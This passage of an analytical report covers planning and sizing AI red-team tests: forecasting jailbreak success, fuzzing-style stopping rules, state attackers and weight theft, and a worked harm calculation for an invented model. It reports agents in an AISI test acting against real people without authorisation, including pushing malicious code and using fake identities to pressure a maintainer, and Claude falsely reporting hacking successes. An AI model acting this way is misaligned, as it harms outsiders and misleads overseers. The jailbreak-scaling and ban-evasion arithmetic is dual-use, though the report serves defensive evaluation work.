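Suppose the best of about 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the best of about 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the best of about 10,000 should work roughly once in 460 tries, and the best of 100,000 once in 60. None of the original 1,000 queries would have looked very dangerous, but an attacker who found the best of 100,000 could expect it to work within an afternoon of repeated tries.

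Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each substance. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was off by about 250-fold. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

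How much a 50-fold error matters depends on the true probability. If the true chance is one in a billion, a forecast of one in 20 million makes little practical difference for a single query. But forecasting one in 100 when the true chance is one in two could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers collected full answers and searched them for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the best query would work more than half the time.

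Even when each query is unlikely to succeed, an attacker who sends many of them can be likely to succeed at least once. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk separately, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 queries.

The method can help a red team divide its budget. The researchers had a cheap model and an expensive one write queries, then used a small sample from each to forecast which would find the more effective query for the same money. They picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the better choice was more than 100 times as effective. A small pilot can therefore help a red team avoid a very poor choice, but it can't reliably identify the better model when the two are close.

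### Bug-finding as species discovery

Software testers have a related problem with fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for faults. Finding no bugs in a week of fuzzing doesn't prove that there are none. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares this to an ecologist surveying insects in a rainforest. The ecologist never sees every species, but can use the rare ones in the sample to estimate how many remain unseen.

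Each input is like a captured insect, and its "species" is what it makes the program do, such as running a particular section of code. The estimate comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Their formula is simple:

chance that the next test finds something new ≈ species seen exactly once ÷ number of tests

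New discoveries should be rare once nearly all the species found have appeared repeatedly. For example, if 10,000 tests have produced five species that appeared only once, the chance that the next test finds a new one is about 0.05%. If many species have appeared only once, the tester is probably still far from finished.

The estimate can also put an upper bound on the chance of finding a bug when none has yet appeared. Most new species would be harmless, but any new bug would be a new species, so the chance of finding a bug should be no higher than the chance of finding a new species. A tester could continue until the estimate fell below an agreed level. Böhme tested the approach by fuzzing six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates became more accurate as testing continued.

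The original formula can be much too pessimistic when one test reveals many things at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which the hundredth test enters a new part of a program and raises the number of code sections seen only once to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Their alternative counts the tests that reach at least one such section. There are three of these tests, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, the alternative's typical error was one-fifth that of the original formula, and testers who used it to decide when to stop would waste about one-seventh as much time.

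An AI red team could apply this to partial failures, such as answers that reveal some restricted information without being seriously harmful. Deciding what counts as a species is harder than it is for software, which has countable sections of code, because two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether two answers failed in the same way. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce 20 partial failures. If reviewers sort them into four broad kinds, each seen several times, the estimated chance that the next attempt produces a new kind is zero, but if they treat all 20 as different, it is 2%.

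The estimate is also harder to justify when testers learn from their results. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* explains that testers can't directly estimate the remaining risk when a fuzzer uses feedback to choose its next inputs, because the chance of finding a bug keeps changing. Human red-teamers adapt even more and make far fewer attempts than a fuzzer, which can run thousands of tests per second.

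### New attacks, new defences and bans

All these methods assume that a larger attacker will do more of what the tester did. Böhme's estimates cover only what a particular fuzzer could eventually find. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries resemble the test queries, and Kazdan and colleagues exclude attacks that learn from earlier failures. These methods therefore leave out the adaptive searches that Nasr and colleagues used to break most of the defences they tested.

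A forecast can be far too low if an attacker uses a new kind of attack. When Hughes and colleagues combined their attack with a second technique, the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with image inputs rose from 32% to 70%. On two Gemini models with audio inputs, the combination needed on average about 1/222 as many attempts to match the original attack's final success rate. Neither improvement could have been predicted from the original curve. A universal jailbreak could change the curve even more abruptly.

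The pattern Panfilov and colleagues found also means that a forecast based on a weak attacking model may not apply to an attacker with a better one. The tester would need a separate curve for each attacking model.

A forecast can be too high or too low if the defence changes after it is made. In a LessWrong discussion of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, one of the researchers expected classifiers on a model's inputs and outputs to change the slope of the curve significantly. A forecast made before a developer adds such a classifier is for a different system from the one attackers will face. The same is true if the developer fixes a weakness during an attack or accidentally introduces one in an update.

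A forecast that ignores account bans will usually be too high. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failed attempt has a 2% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker who could make 5,000 attempts without interruption would have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. With bans, an account lasts about 50 attempts on average and has a 4.8% chance of succeeding before it is banned. The attacker would need about 62 accounts to reach a 95% chance of success, assuming the developer doesn't link them. A tester whose own accounts are exempt from bans should therefore measure the ban rate separately and forecast how many accounts and attempts an attack would take.

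## Whether limited budgets understate the risk from states

Anyone who forecasts from a small test assumes that a stronger attacker would do more of what the testers did. A state can also do things that testers can't, such as extorting a developer's employee or exploiting a software flaw that nobody else has found. However, states employ experts and can run their own AI models, so they may gain less from misusing someone else's. A limited budget understates the risk from states most in tests of weight security and less in capability tests. For many safeguard tests it currently makes little difference, because small teams already find jailbreaks.

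### What a state can spend

Governments can fund attacks on a scale that no testing company could match. RAND cites a US Department of Defense budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. It also cites reports that put North Korea's spending at about $400 million to $800 million. A $1 million red-team contract is 0.1% of the maximum budget for OC5, the highest level on RAND's scale of attackers.

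Even so, states have to choose their targets. The US sum would pay for only three operations at OC5's limit of $1 billion, and North Korea's would not pay for one. RAND notes that even the most advanced states rarely run operations on this scale. An AI developer would face one only if a state ranked it above almost every other target. That is plausible for a company whose model could alter the military balance, but much less so for one whose model is no better than those anyone can download.

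Smaller state operations are far more common. The leading countries can carry out more than 100 operations a year at OC4, the next level down. RAND's feasibility scores describe the chance that a single operation succeeds, so repeated attempts would raise the risk. If each operation had a 2% chance of stealing a model, there would be a 33% chance that at least one of 20 independent operations succeeded.

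States may also use methods that testers have never heard of. RAND gives many examples of states that developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. A team that knows only published techniques can't test for such attacks, however many hours it has.

### What an attack costs a state that has already paid for it

Testers often estimate the cost of an attack by adding up what an outsider would pay for each part. RAND argues that this greatly overstates the cost to a state, which may already have the necessary tools, staff and infrastructure. For a state, the relevant cost is the extra cost of one more attack.

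RAND's example is a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser, estimated to cost $500,000 to buy or develop. If each use has a 10% chance of exposing the flaw and getting it fixed, a state could expect to use it about ten times, at an average of $50,000 per operation. An attacker who needed it only once would pay the full $500,000. An AI developer that relied on the higher figure might wrongly conclude that its model wasn't worth stealing.

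Marginal cost can also make an attack look too cheap. A state may save an unused flaw for a more valuable target, because each use risks losing it. Past investment in jailbreaks may also lose its value sooner than investment in software flaws. A flaw in widely used software can survive for years, but an AI developer may replace its model or classifiers within months and make a collection of jailbreaks useless. The state would keep its skills and automated tools for finding new ones. The argument from marginal cost is therefore stronger for the theft of weights than for jailbreaks.

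### Disagreement about the strongest attackers

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do, and they also had very different views on how to stop them. Some thought the defences RAND recommends against criminal groups would be enough against everyone. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

This disagreement leaves testers without a settled description of the state they are supposed to imitate. It doesn't show that tests understate the risk, since the less worried experts could be right. RAND interviewed 32 people, six of whom were government national security staff who specialised in information security. Most interviewees commented on fewer than half of the attack methods. Estimates for the top levels may therefore depend on a few people's knowledge, some of it secret.

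Testers also lack a common standard for how strong an elite red team should be. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that top-tier red-teaming has no general standards and that teams often lack resources. The paper draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from fields including industry and government, who ranked writing specifications for such tests as the second most cost-effective way to improve AI security.

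Three of the paper's authors could profit from this argument because they work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers and governments. Two of them are co-founders who own shares in the company. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could benefit from the recommendations, including the one on red-teaming, and that its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Independent reviewers knew about all these interests when they assessed the paper.

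The paper also isn't independent confirmation of RAND's earlier work on model theft, because Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav are authors of both, and Lahav co-founded Irregular. Still, anyone can check whether a published standard exists, while the claim that red teams are short of resources depends more on the authors' judgement.

### Capability tests and the help a state already has

Testers can learn little from a capability test about the risk a state poses unless they also consider what the state could do without the model. A government with an established weapons programme may already know everything the model can explain. If testers ask only whether the programme would succeed, they might find no uplift.

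The model could still speed up the programme. Suppose the work requires 200 specialist-years. With 50 specialists, the state would need four years, or 3.2 years if AI made each specialist 25% more productive. A larger testing budget wouldn't reveal this gain unless the testers measured time.

Weaker states might gain more from AI help than stronger ones. A government could have money and laboratories but few trained specialists. A developer that assumes all states are equally capable might dismiss the risk from such a government because the strongest states don't need help.

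States can also use other models, but the best open-weight ones are several months behind on cyber tasks. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading US closed models in cyber capability. A few governments could train a better model or take control of a domestic company's best one. For most other governments, access to a leading closed model would be worth several months of progress, which could matter a great deal in a cyberattack but very little in a decade-long weapons programme.

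When a model does add to a state's abilities, a test with a low token cap can miss much of the effect. If the trend in AISI's illustration of its cyber results continued, a model that succeeded 30% of the time with 50 million tokens would succeed about 66% of the time for a state that used 100 times as many. A test capped at 50 million tokens would measure less than half of the state's success rate.

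Developers can often afford to close this gap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per attack on AISI's hardest simulated network, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000. That is a large bill for a small non-profit, but not for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model.

A state's private data is much harder to match. Wallace and colleagues had no examples of previously unknown software flaws to use when they retrained gpt-oss, but an intelligence agency may have a large collection of them. If it also had a model's weights, it could fine-tune the model on that collection and perhaps produce abilities that testers with public data would never see. Giving testers more access to the model wouldn't solve this, because they still wouldn't have the state's data.

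### Safeguard tests when a state has other options

AISI's specialists needed several hours at most to jailbreak the models they timed. For models like these, a larger red-teaming budget wouldn't change what a developer should conclude about the risk from states, because if a few specialists can find a jailbreak in a day, an intelligence agency can too.

The budget matters more when a model survives the test. One model survived an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts in Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty. The 100 people in an OC4 operation could work about 180,000 hours in a year, 38 times as many. It would be unwise to assume that safeguards that survived the bounty would also survive such an operation.

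A state might not need to jailbreak a model, though. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers, or steal a closed model's weights and remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may not stop it either. AISI found that such filtering worked well in open-weight protein models but might not last after fine-tuning. States also have a reason to avoid foreign AI companies, whose records could reveal the states' plans and targets.

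States can use open-weight models or steal a model's weights, which is a good reason not to spend most of a safeguard budget on imitating state attackers. But open-weight models are less capable, and stealing weights takes time and can fail. A state that needs the best model today may still try to misuse it through an ordinary account.

### Tests of weight security

A limited budget is most misleading when testers try to steal a model's weights. RAND pairs each of its five levels of attacker with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible at the time. It also thought that standard products and practices couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Gekker and colleagues expect SL5 to take at least five years of sustained work.

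A test that finds nothing is therefore very weak evidence of safety from the strongest states. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that such a state could break in, and that its red team would have a 20% chance of finding a way in if one existed. If the team finds nothing, the developer should still be about 88% sure that the state could break in.

More money wouldn't let testers copy everything a state does. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal model weights includes bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired and tampering with suppliers' products. A hired team can't lawfully extort an employee, and a developer usually can't give the team permission to attack another company.

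Infiltration is a realistic danger. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get IT jobs at US companies, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. Testers who only attack from outside would not learn what such insiders could take.

### Using access in place of a state's resources

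Developers can partly make up for these limits by giving testers access that a state would have to work for. This saves the testers time or lets them skip a step they couldn't lawfully carry out.

| What a state might have | What the developer can give testers | What the test can then measure |
|---|---|---|
| Years to study the developer's systems | The system's design and source code | Whether someone who understands the system can break in |
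| A spy or a bribed employee | An employee's credentials | How much an insider could reach |
| A secret way past one layer of defence | A starting point behind that layer | Whether the other layers hold |
| A jailbreak, or stolen weights | A version of the model without safeguards | What the model can do for someone who has got past them |

RAND includes most of this in its requirements for SL3. The developer must hire an elite outside team with a record of finding and exploiting weaknesses, and give it substantial funding for complicated attacks. The team receives the system's design, its code and employee credentials, and can ask for any other access or information that would help it test another part of the system. It must pay special attention to how people and programs reach the weights and how the system checks who they are. The requirements don't specify an amount of funding, so two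 developers could spend very different sums and both claim to meet them.

SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. For SL4, which should stop most state operations, RAND also calls for testers with a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. In another SL4 exercise, testers start from the server that holds the weights and look for ways to get them out, which saves them the months a state might spend reaching the server. At SL5, the developer also has a dedicated team that searches for previously unknown flaws.

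A system at SL3 should have two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. RAND wants testers to attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, the whole system fails the test.

Testing each layer separately makes a small test much more informative. Suppose a system has four layers and a red team has an independent 10% chance of breaking each one. The team would get through all four only once in 10,000 tries, so a test of the whole system would almost certainly find nothing. If the team attacked each layer separately, it would have a 34% chance of breaking at least one. The developer could then repair a layer that might otherwise have been the only protection against a state with secret ways past the other three.

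The 1-in-10,000 figure would be badly wrong if the layers shared a weakness, such as a single administrator's account that controls all four. Testers should therefore also try attacks that could defeat several layers at once, using the credentials of the most powerful employees.

Versions of a model without safeguards serve the same purpose in capability tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), developers allow the institute to switch off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. A state might need weeks to get around these safeguards, so the developer has to estimate that effort separately.

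### What access can't supply

Testers can't learn how a state operates from source code and credentials alone. *AI Integrity* (2026), which concerns hidden backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, points out that testers seldom have all the necessary skills. Traditional cyber red teams know how to break into infrastructure but typically don't know how to attack machine-learning systems. Specialists in machine-learning security understand the models but may not have a state's tradecraft, the practical skills of covert operations. A developer that hired only one kind of expert could leave a large part of the attack untested.

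There may be no known way yet to test for some attacks. *AI Integrity* says it is unclear how to red-team the poisoning of pre-training data, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data for a model's initial training. A fully realistic test might require a developer to train a frontier model on deliberately corrupted data, which would leave the developer with an extremely expensive model that it couldn't safely use.

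Access also can't give a red team a state's patience. Suppose a developer makes one serious configuration mistake a year and corrects it after a week. A four-week red-team exercise has about a 10% chance of overlapping with that week. A state that watches the system all year would have a good chance of noticing the mistake, even if its staff were no more skilled than the red team.

Governments could help with some of these problems. *AI Integrity* recommends that the US government fund periodic exercises in which expert teams try to compromise AI systems at frontier companies. Gekker and colleagues argue that government-run tests can be better than commercial ones because they can draw on real intelligence about attackers. This view is less obviously in Irregular's interest, though the company also works for governments. AISI also considers the use of national security information an advantage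 of state-backed evaluators.

Gekker and colleagues also suggest that continuous testing may be more valuable than occasional exercises. They compare it to nuclear regulation in the United States, where at least two government inspectors work full time at each operating reactor site. A permanent team would be much more likely to notice a mistake that lasts only a week.

However, an intelligence agency might not want to use its best methods in these tests. If it exploited a secret flaw, the developer would want to fix the flaw, and the agency might no longer be able to use it in its own operations. The agency could instead tell the developer to assume that a particular layer of defence had failed and to let testers start behind it. The developer would learn whether its other defences held without learning what the flaw was.

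### What states have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes reported successes it hadn't achieved, so the hackers had to check its results.

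This case is strong evidence that states have some use for a foreign company's model. The group could have run an open-weight model in private, but it chose a closed one that had safeguards and let the company monitor the group's activity. However, the group relied mainly on common hacking tools. AI seems to have let a few people do much more work, without giving them a new kind of attack.

Google similarly reported in January 2025 that government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models. The groups had become more productive, but Google hadn't seen them develop new capabilities. In November 2025 Google reported that APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, had used malware against Ukraine that queried an open-weight model while it ran. Because states have used both hosted and open-weight models, testing only one kind would miss part of the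 risk.

Evidence from 2026 covers attackers in general, not only states. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. AI had let attackers work faster, more persistently and at a larger scale, at lower cost. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

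The NCSC's chief executive had made much the same point three weeks earlier. Martin (2026) quotes him in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* as blaming weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

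This could change quickly as models improve. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It was reacting to the two OpenAI models that had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, a result it called "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The November finding describes what attackers had been doing, and they may need some time to catch up with what the newest models can do in a test.

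### Attacks that nobody detects

All the evidence about state attacks comes from those that somebody noticed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Most state-level intrusions also last for years before anyone discovers them, so the most skilled AI-assisted operations of 2026 may remain unknown until much later.

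States can seem less capable than they are if defenders detect their sophisticated operations less often than their crude ones. Suppose states carried out 100 operations of each kind, and defenders detected half of the crude ones but only 5% of the sophisticated ones. The public record would contain 50 crude operations and five sophisticated ones, so about 91% of known operations would be crude, compared with 50% of all operations.

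AI companies have an even narrower view because they mostly see what happens on their own services. If a state runs a downloaded model on its own computers, Anthropic and Google have no record of it unless they find traces of the attack elsewhere. The absence of new methods from their reports is therefore weak evidence that states don't have any.

The known cases are still useful for planning tests because they show that state-backed hackers misuse hosted models and can succeed with familiar methods. A red team that spent its whole budget on exotic attacks could miss an easier attack that a state would try first.

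### How realistic a test can safely be

Even testers with enough money and access may have to limit their tests, because a realistic attack can harm people outside them. AISI learned this in July 2026, when it tested seven models on two simulated networks. It gave the agents access to the open internet because a capable human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities.

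In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations without AISI's authorisation. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems and stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

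Faulty instructions led some of the agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task within its rules. But agents also took unauthorised actions in some runs where they had the information they needed. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. This reuse also matters for the statistics, because evaluators usually calculate success rates as if runs were independent.

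A state's hackers could deliberately do what these agents did. Corrupting software that a target depends on, or deceiving the people who maintain it, may be easier than attacking a well-defended network directly. Testers can't let agents do this to people who haven't agreed to take part, so their results may leave out some of a state's best options.

AISI reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could then resume most of its testing. Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which used to be standard in AISI's cyber tests.

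These restrictions could lower a model's score. An agent that can't download a tool or read about a newly published flaw may fail where one run by a state would succeed. Testers can restore some realism by putting approved tools and documents inside the test network and by simulating the outside people and companies that an attacker might target. AISI has used simulations to study unsanctioned supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra. It is hard to know how well such results carry over to real attacks, because a simulated maintainer might be easier or harder to deceive than a real one.

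Testers should therefore report what their agents could reach outside the test network. Suppose a model solved 40% of a set of tasks with internet access in June, and a slightly better model solved 35% without it in October. A reader who didn't know about the change in access might conclude that the newer model was less dangerous.

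## Working out a budget and knowing when to stop

A developer can turn the methods described so far into a procedure for choosing a red-team budget:

1. Name the decision and write down which results would change it.
2. Choose the attacker.
3. Convert the attacker's resources into tokens, expert hours and access.
4. Test at several budgets.
5. Extend the results to the attacker's budget.
6. Add a margin for anything the attacker may do better than the testers.
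7. Decide, or pay for another test if it could change the decision.
8. Set a date for retesting.

The example below takes a closed model, model C, through these steps. All figures about model C are invented.

### The decision and the attacker

The developer wants to sell access to model C to anyone, but suspects criminals could use it to break into company networks. It could instead limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to vetted security firms. It estimates this restriction would cost the company and its customers $8 million a year, so it will sell the model openly only if it expects criminal use to add less than that in damage each year. It also decides it won't need to test its safeguards if the unprotected model would solve fewer than 50 of 100 cyber tasks for a criminal group. Writing these rules down before testing makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

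The attacker is a criminal group at OC3, with ten professionals, six months and $1 million. Wages take $600,000, and accounts and infrastructure take $100,000, which leaves $300,000 for tokens. The group wants to attack 75 companies, so it can spend $4,000 on tokens for each. At $2 per million tokens, which is close to the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, $4,000 buys five attempts of 400 million tokens each.

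Two of the ten people will work with the model for three months, or about 1,000 hours between them. They have only ordinary accounts, so the developer gives its safeguard testers ordinary accounts too. It gives its capability testers a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

### Several budgets from one set of runs

The capability testers make five attempts at each of 100 tasks, with a cap of 100 million tokens per attempt. They can use the same runs to learn what the model would do with fewer tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends imposing lower budgets on completed runs afterwards, as AISI did for its time horizons.

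This method can't show what would happen above the original cap. In *Beyond Success Rate*, DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to gain almost nothing on Cybench from a larger budget, but its runs had a low cap. The reconstructed scores may also be slightly too low, because an agent that expects 100 million tokens may plan differently from one that expects 5 million. For this reason, METR recommends telling agents their budget, though it is unclear how much difference this makes.

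| Token cap per attempt | Successes in 500 attempts | Tasks solved at least twice | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 1 | $1,000 | $200 |
| 5 million | 60 | 16 | $4,700 | $78 |
| 20 million | 130 | 32 | $16,600 | $128 |
| 50 million | 175 | 41 | $37,200 | $213 |
| 100 million | 210 | 48 | $67,800 | $323 |

The developer pays only the $67,800 in the last row, since the other rows come from the same runs.

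### Cost per success

Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives the example of a model that solved a cryptography challenge in only 1.7% of attempts. Each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224 despite the low success rate. On a harder challenge, the model succeeded 4.16% of the time at about $965 per success, and many criminals could afford either amount.

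As the token cap rises, model C's cost per success falls from $200 to $78 and then rises to $323. With a cap of 1 million tokens, almost all the money goes to attempts that stop too early to succeed. Raising the cap to 5 million lets many of them finish. Above that, more and more of the money goes to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or would fail with any amount of compute. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise on their own difficult cyber challenges.

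The token cap with the lowest cost per success is a poor guide to what the model can do. Model C succeeded 60 times at 5 million tokens and 210 times at 100 million. If success rises with the logarithm of the budget, each doubling adds about the same number of successes but costs roughly twice as much as the previous one. Cost per success is therefore lowest at a small budget, while the number of successes keeps rising as the budget grows.

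Attackers may also have good reason to spend more than the cheapest amount. A group with many possible targets could stop each attempt at 5 million tokens and move on, but one that wants a particular company's data would keep going. Raising the cap from 50 million to 100 million tokens produced 35 more successes at about $870 each, still less than many experts would charge for two days' work.

Irregular recommends deciding when to stop a test based on the attacker's resources, with a buffer in case attackers have better tools. It also wants evaluators to report how much they spent on tasks the model never solved. Model C failed all five attempts on 39 tasks, at about $1,000 per task. That is much better evidence of a limit on the model's ability than stopping after $2 would have been, but the criminal group could spend four times the $1,000.

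The measure is less useful for states, which may get only one chance at a well-guarded network and so care more about succeeding on the first or second try than about the average cost.

### Looking for the ceiling

AISI is working to define a "minimum informative budget", which it would find by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. If it does, the budget is too small to show the model's limit. If extra tokens only help the model solve the same tasks more reliably, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve has levelled off.

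McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five independent attempts succeed, which excludes most lucky successes. They also measure how steeply a curve is rising at the cap:

growth per tenfold increase in tokens = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

They describe growth of less than one percentage point in their results as weak. A tester could also use this threshold to decide when to stop. For model C, doubling the cap raised the number of tasks within reach from 41 to 48. That is growth of 7 ÷ 0.301, or about 23 points, per tenfold increase in the cap, so the test has clearly not reached the model's ceiling.

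The number of attempts that run out of tokens is less informative. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit a cap of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. Doubling the cap made almost no difference, because the model was using its tokens unproductively. Even so, we can't tell from one doubling what the model would do with 50 million tokens.

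Model C has been solving about seven more tasks with each doubling of the tokens per attempt. The criminal group's 400 million tokens per attempt are two doublings above the cap, so extending the trend gives 62 tasks. This may be too high, because *When Agents Slow Down* found that long attempts eventually improve no faster than the logarithm of the number of tokens, and usually more slowly. That study measured the quality of solutions, so its finding may not apply exactly to the number of tasks solved.

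The developer can stop the capability test here even though the curve is still rising. Model C would fall below the threshold of 50 tasks only if quadrupling the budget added no more than one task. Continuing the 290 failed attempts to 400 million tokens could cost another $174,000 and would almost certainly lead to the same decision, which is to test the safeguards. The developer would have to continue the capability test if it wanted to publish the model's ceiling.

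### Turning red-team hours into expected harm

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the evaluation into five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It lists the safeguards, including those that block harmful answers, those that keep attackers from getting access and those that keep the other protections effective over time. It then gathers evidence, preferably with outside help, and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough, so a strong test result with no plan for new jailbreaks would be incomplete.

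For model C, the developer hires five pairs of specialists to work separately. The pairs find universal jailbreaks after 500, 700, 800, 900 and 1,100 hours of combined work, including time added for account bans. At $100 an hour, the 4,000 hours cost $400,000. The pairs took 800 hours on average, but the developer can't judge from that average alone whether the safeguards are good enough.

Clymer and colleagues show how to turn such hours into an estimate of harm. They do this as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their "uplift model" needs seven inputs:

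| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts at serious misuse per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage from each success | Expert judgement |
| How much time attackers are willing to spend | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without AI, for each amount of time | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with the unprotected model, for each amount of time | Expert judgement, using capability tests |
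| Number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day | Expert judgement, using capability tests |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | The red team |

The red team measures only the last of these directly. The others are estimates or guesses, possibly based on very little data.

The expected harm in a year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) *dt*

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage per success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how attackers' willingness to spend time varies. The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with the protected model. The difference is the harm that releasing the model adds.

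Safeguards reduce harm by using up attackers' time. If an attacker would have a 25% chance of success after 500 hours with an unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 500 hours, the attacker needs 1,000 hours to reach the same chance, and some attackers will give up before then.

Clymer and colleagues designed their safety case for novices with less than $30,000, but the developer of model C can use the same calculation for criminal groups. Suppose 50 groups a year each spend 1,000 hours on an attack, and each success causes $2 million in damage. Without AI, 10% succeed. With an unprotected model, the chance of success rises by one percentage point for every 20 hours of work, reaching 50% after 1,000 hours. Groups that would do better without the model don't use it.

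| Attackers' speed at finding jailbreaks | Average time to find one | Average chance of success | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the red team's | 1,600 hours | 10% | $0 |
| Same as the red team's | 800 hours | 14% | $4 million |
| Twice the red team's | 400 hours | 30% | $20 million |
| Four times the red team's | 200 hours | 40% | $30 million |

If the red team is only half as fast as real attackers, the true harm is $20 million a year rather than $4 million, and the developer would wrongly sell the model openly. If the red team is twice as fast, the developer makes the opposite mistake and expects harm that won't happen.

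The spread of the red team's results matters as well as the average. A group that took 800 hours would have a 10% chance of success, no better than without AI, so a developer that used only the average would expect no added harm. But groups as fast as the quickest pair would have a 25% chance, and slower groups wouldn't offset that increase, because they would do no worse than they would have without the model.

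Clymer and colleagues try to make sure the red team is better than the attackers. The developer hires people with a record of getting past safeguards, pays them bonuses for succeeding and drops those who do much worse than the others. No red teamer should own shares in the company, since they might then benefit from failing. The red team can also buy jailbreaks on black markets if attackers could. These measures should make the red team better than most novices, but a professional criminal group could be as good as the people the developer hires.

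The uplift model also makes simplifying assumptions, some of which Clymer and colleagues acknowledge are false. It assumes that attempts are independent, that AI helps attackers only by saving them time, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Independence is especially doubtful for jailbreaks. If one group published a universal jailbreak for model C, the others could skip the search, and the added damage could approach $40 million a year.

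Clymer and colleagues studied this danger by simulating a universal jailbreak that appears after release. In their example, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, so a developer that could fix or restrict the model within one month would have enough time. The one-month limit is arbitrary, and they warn that a month would be too long if attackers could cause large-scale harm within days. Cyberattacks may work that quickly, so the developer of model C would need to respond much faster.

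Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than having no model. It at least shows which guess matters most. For model C, the developer could learn more by finding out how its red team compares with real criminals than by measuring the 800 hours more precisely. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this kind of safety case as one of several options. A developer could instead argue that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, but the capability test has ruled out that argument for model C.

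### When another test is worth its price

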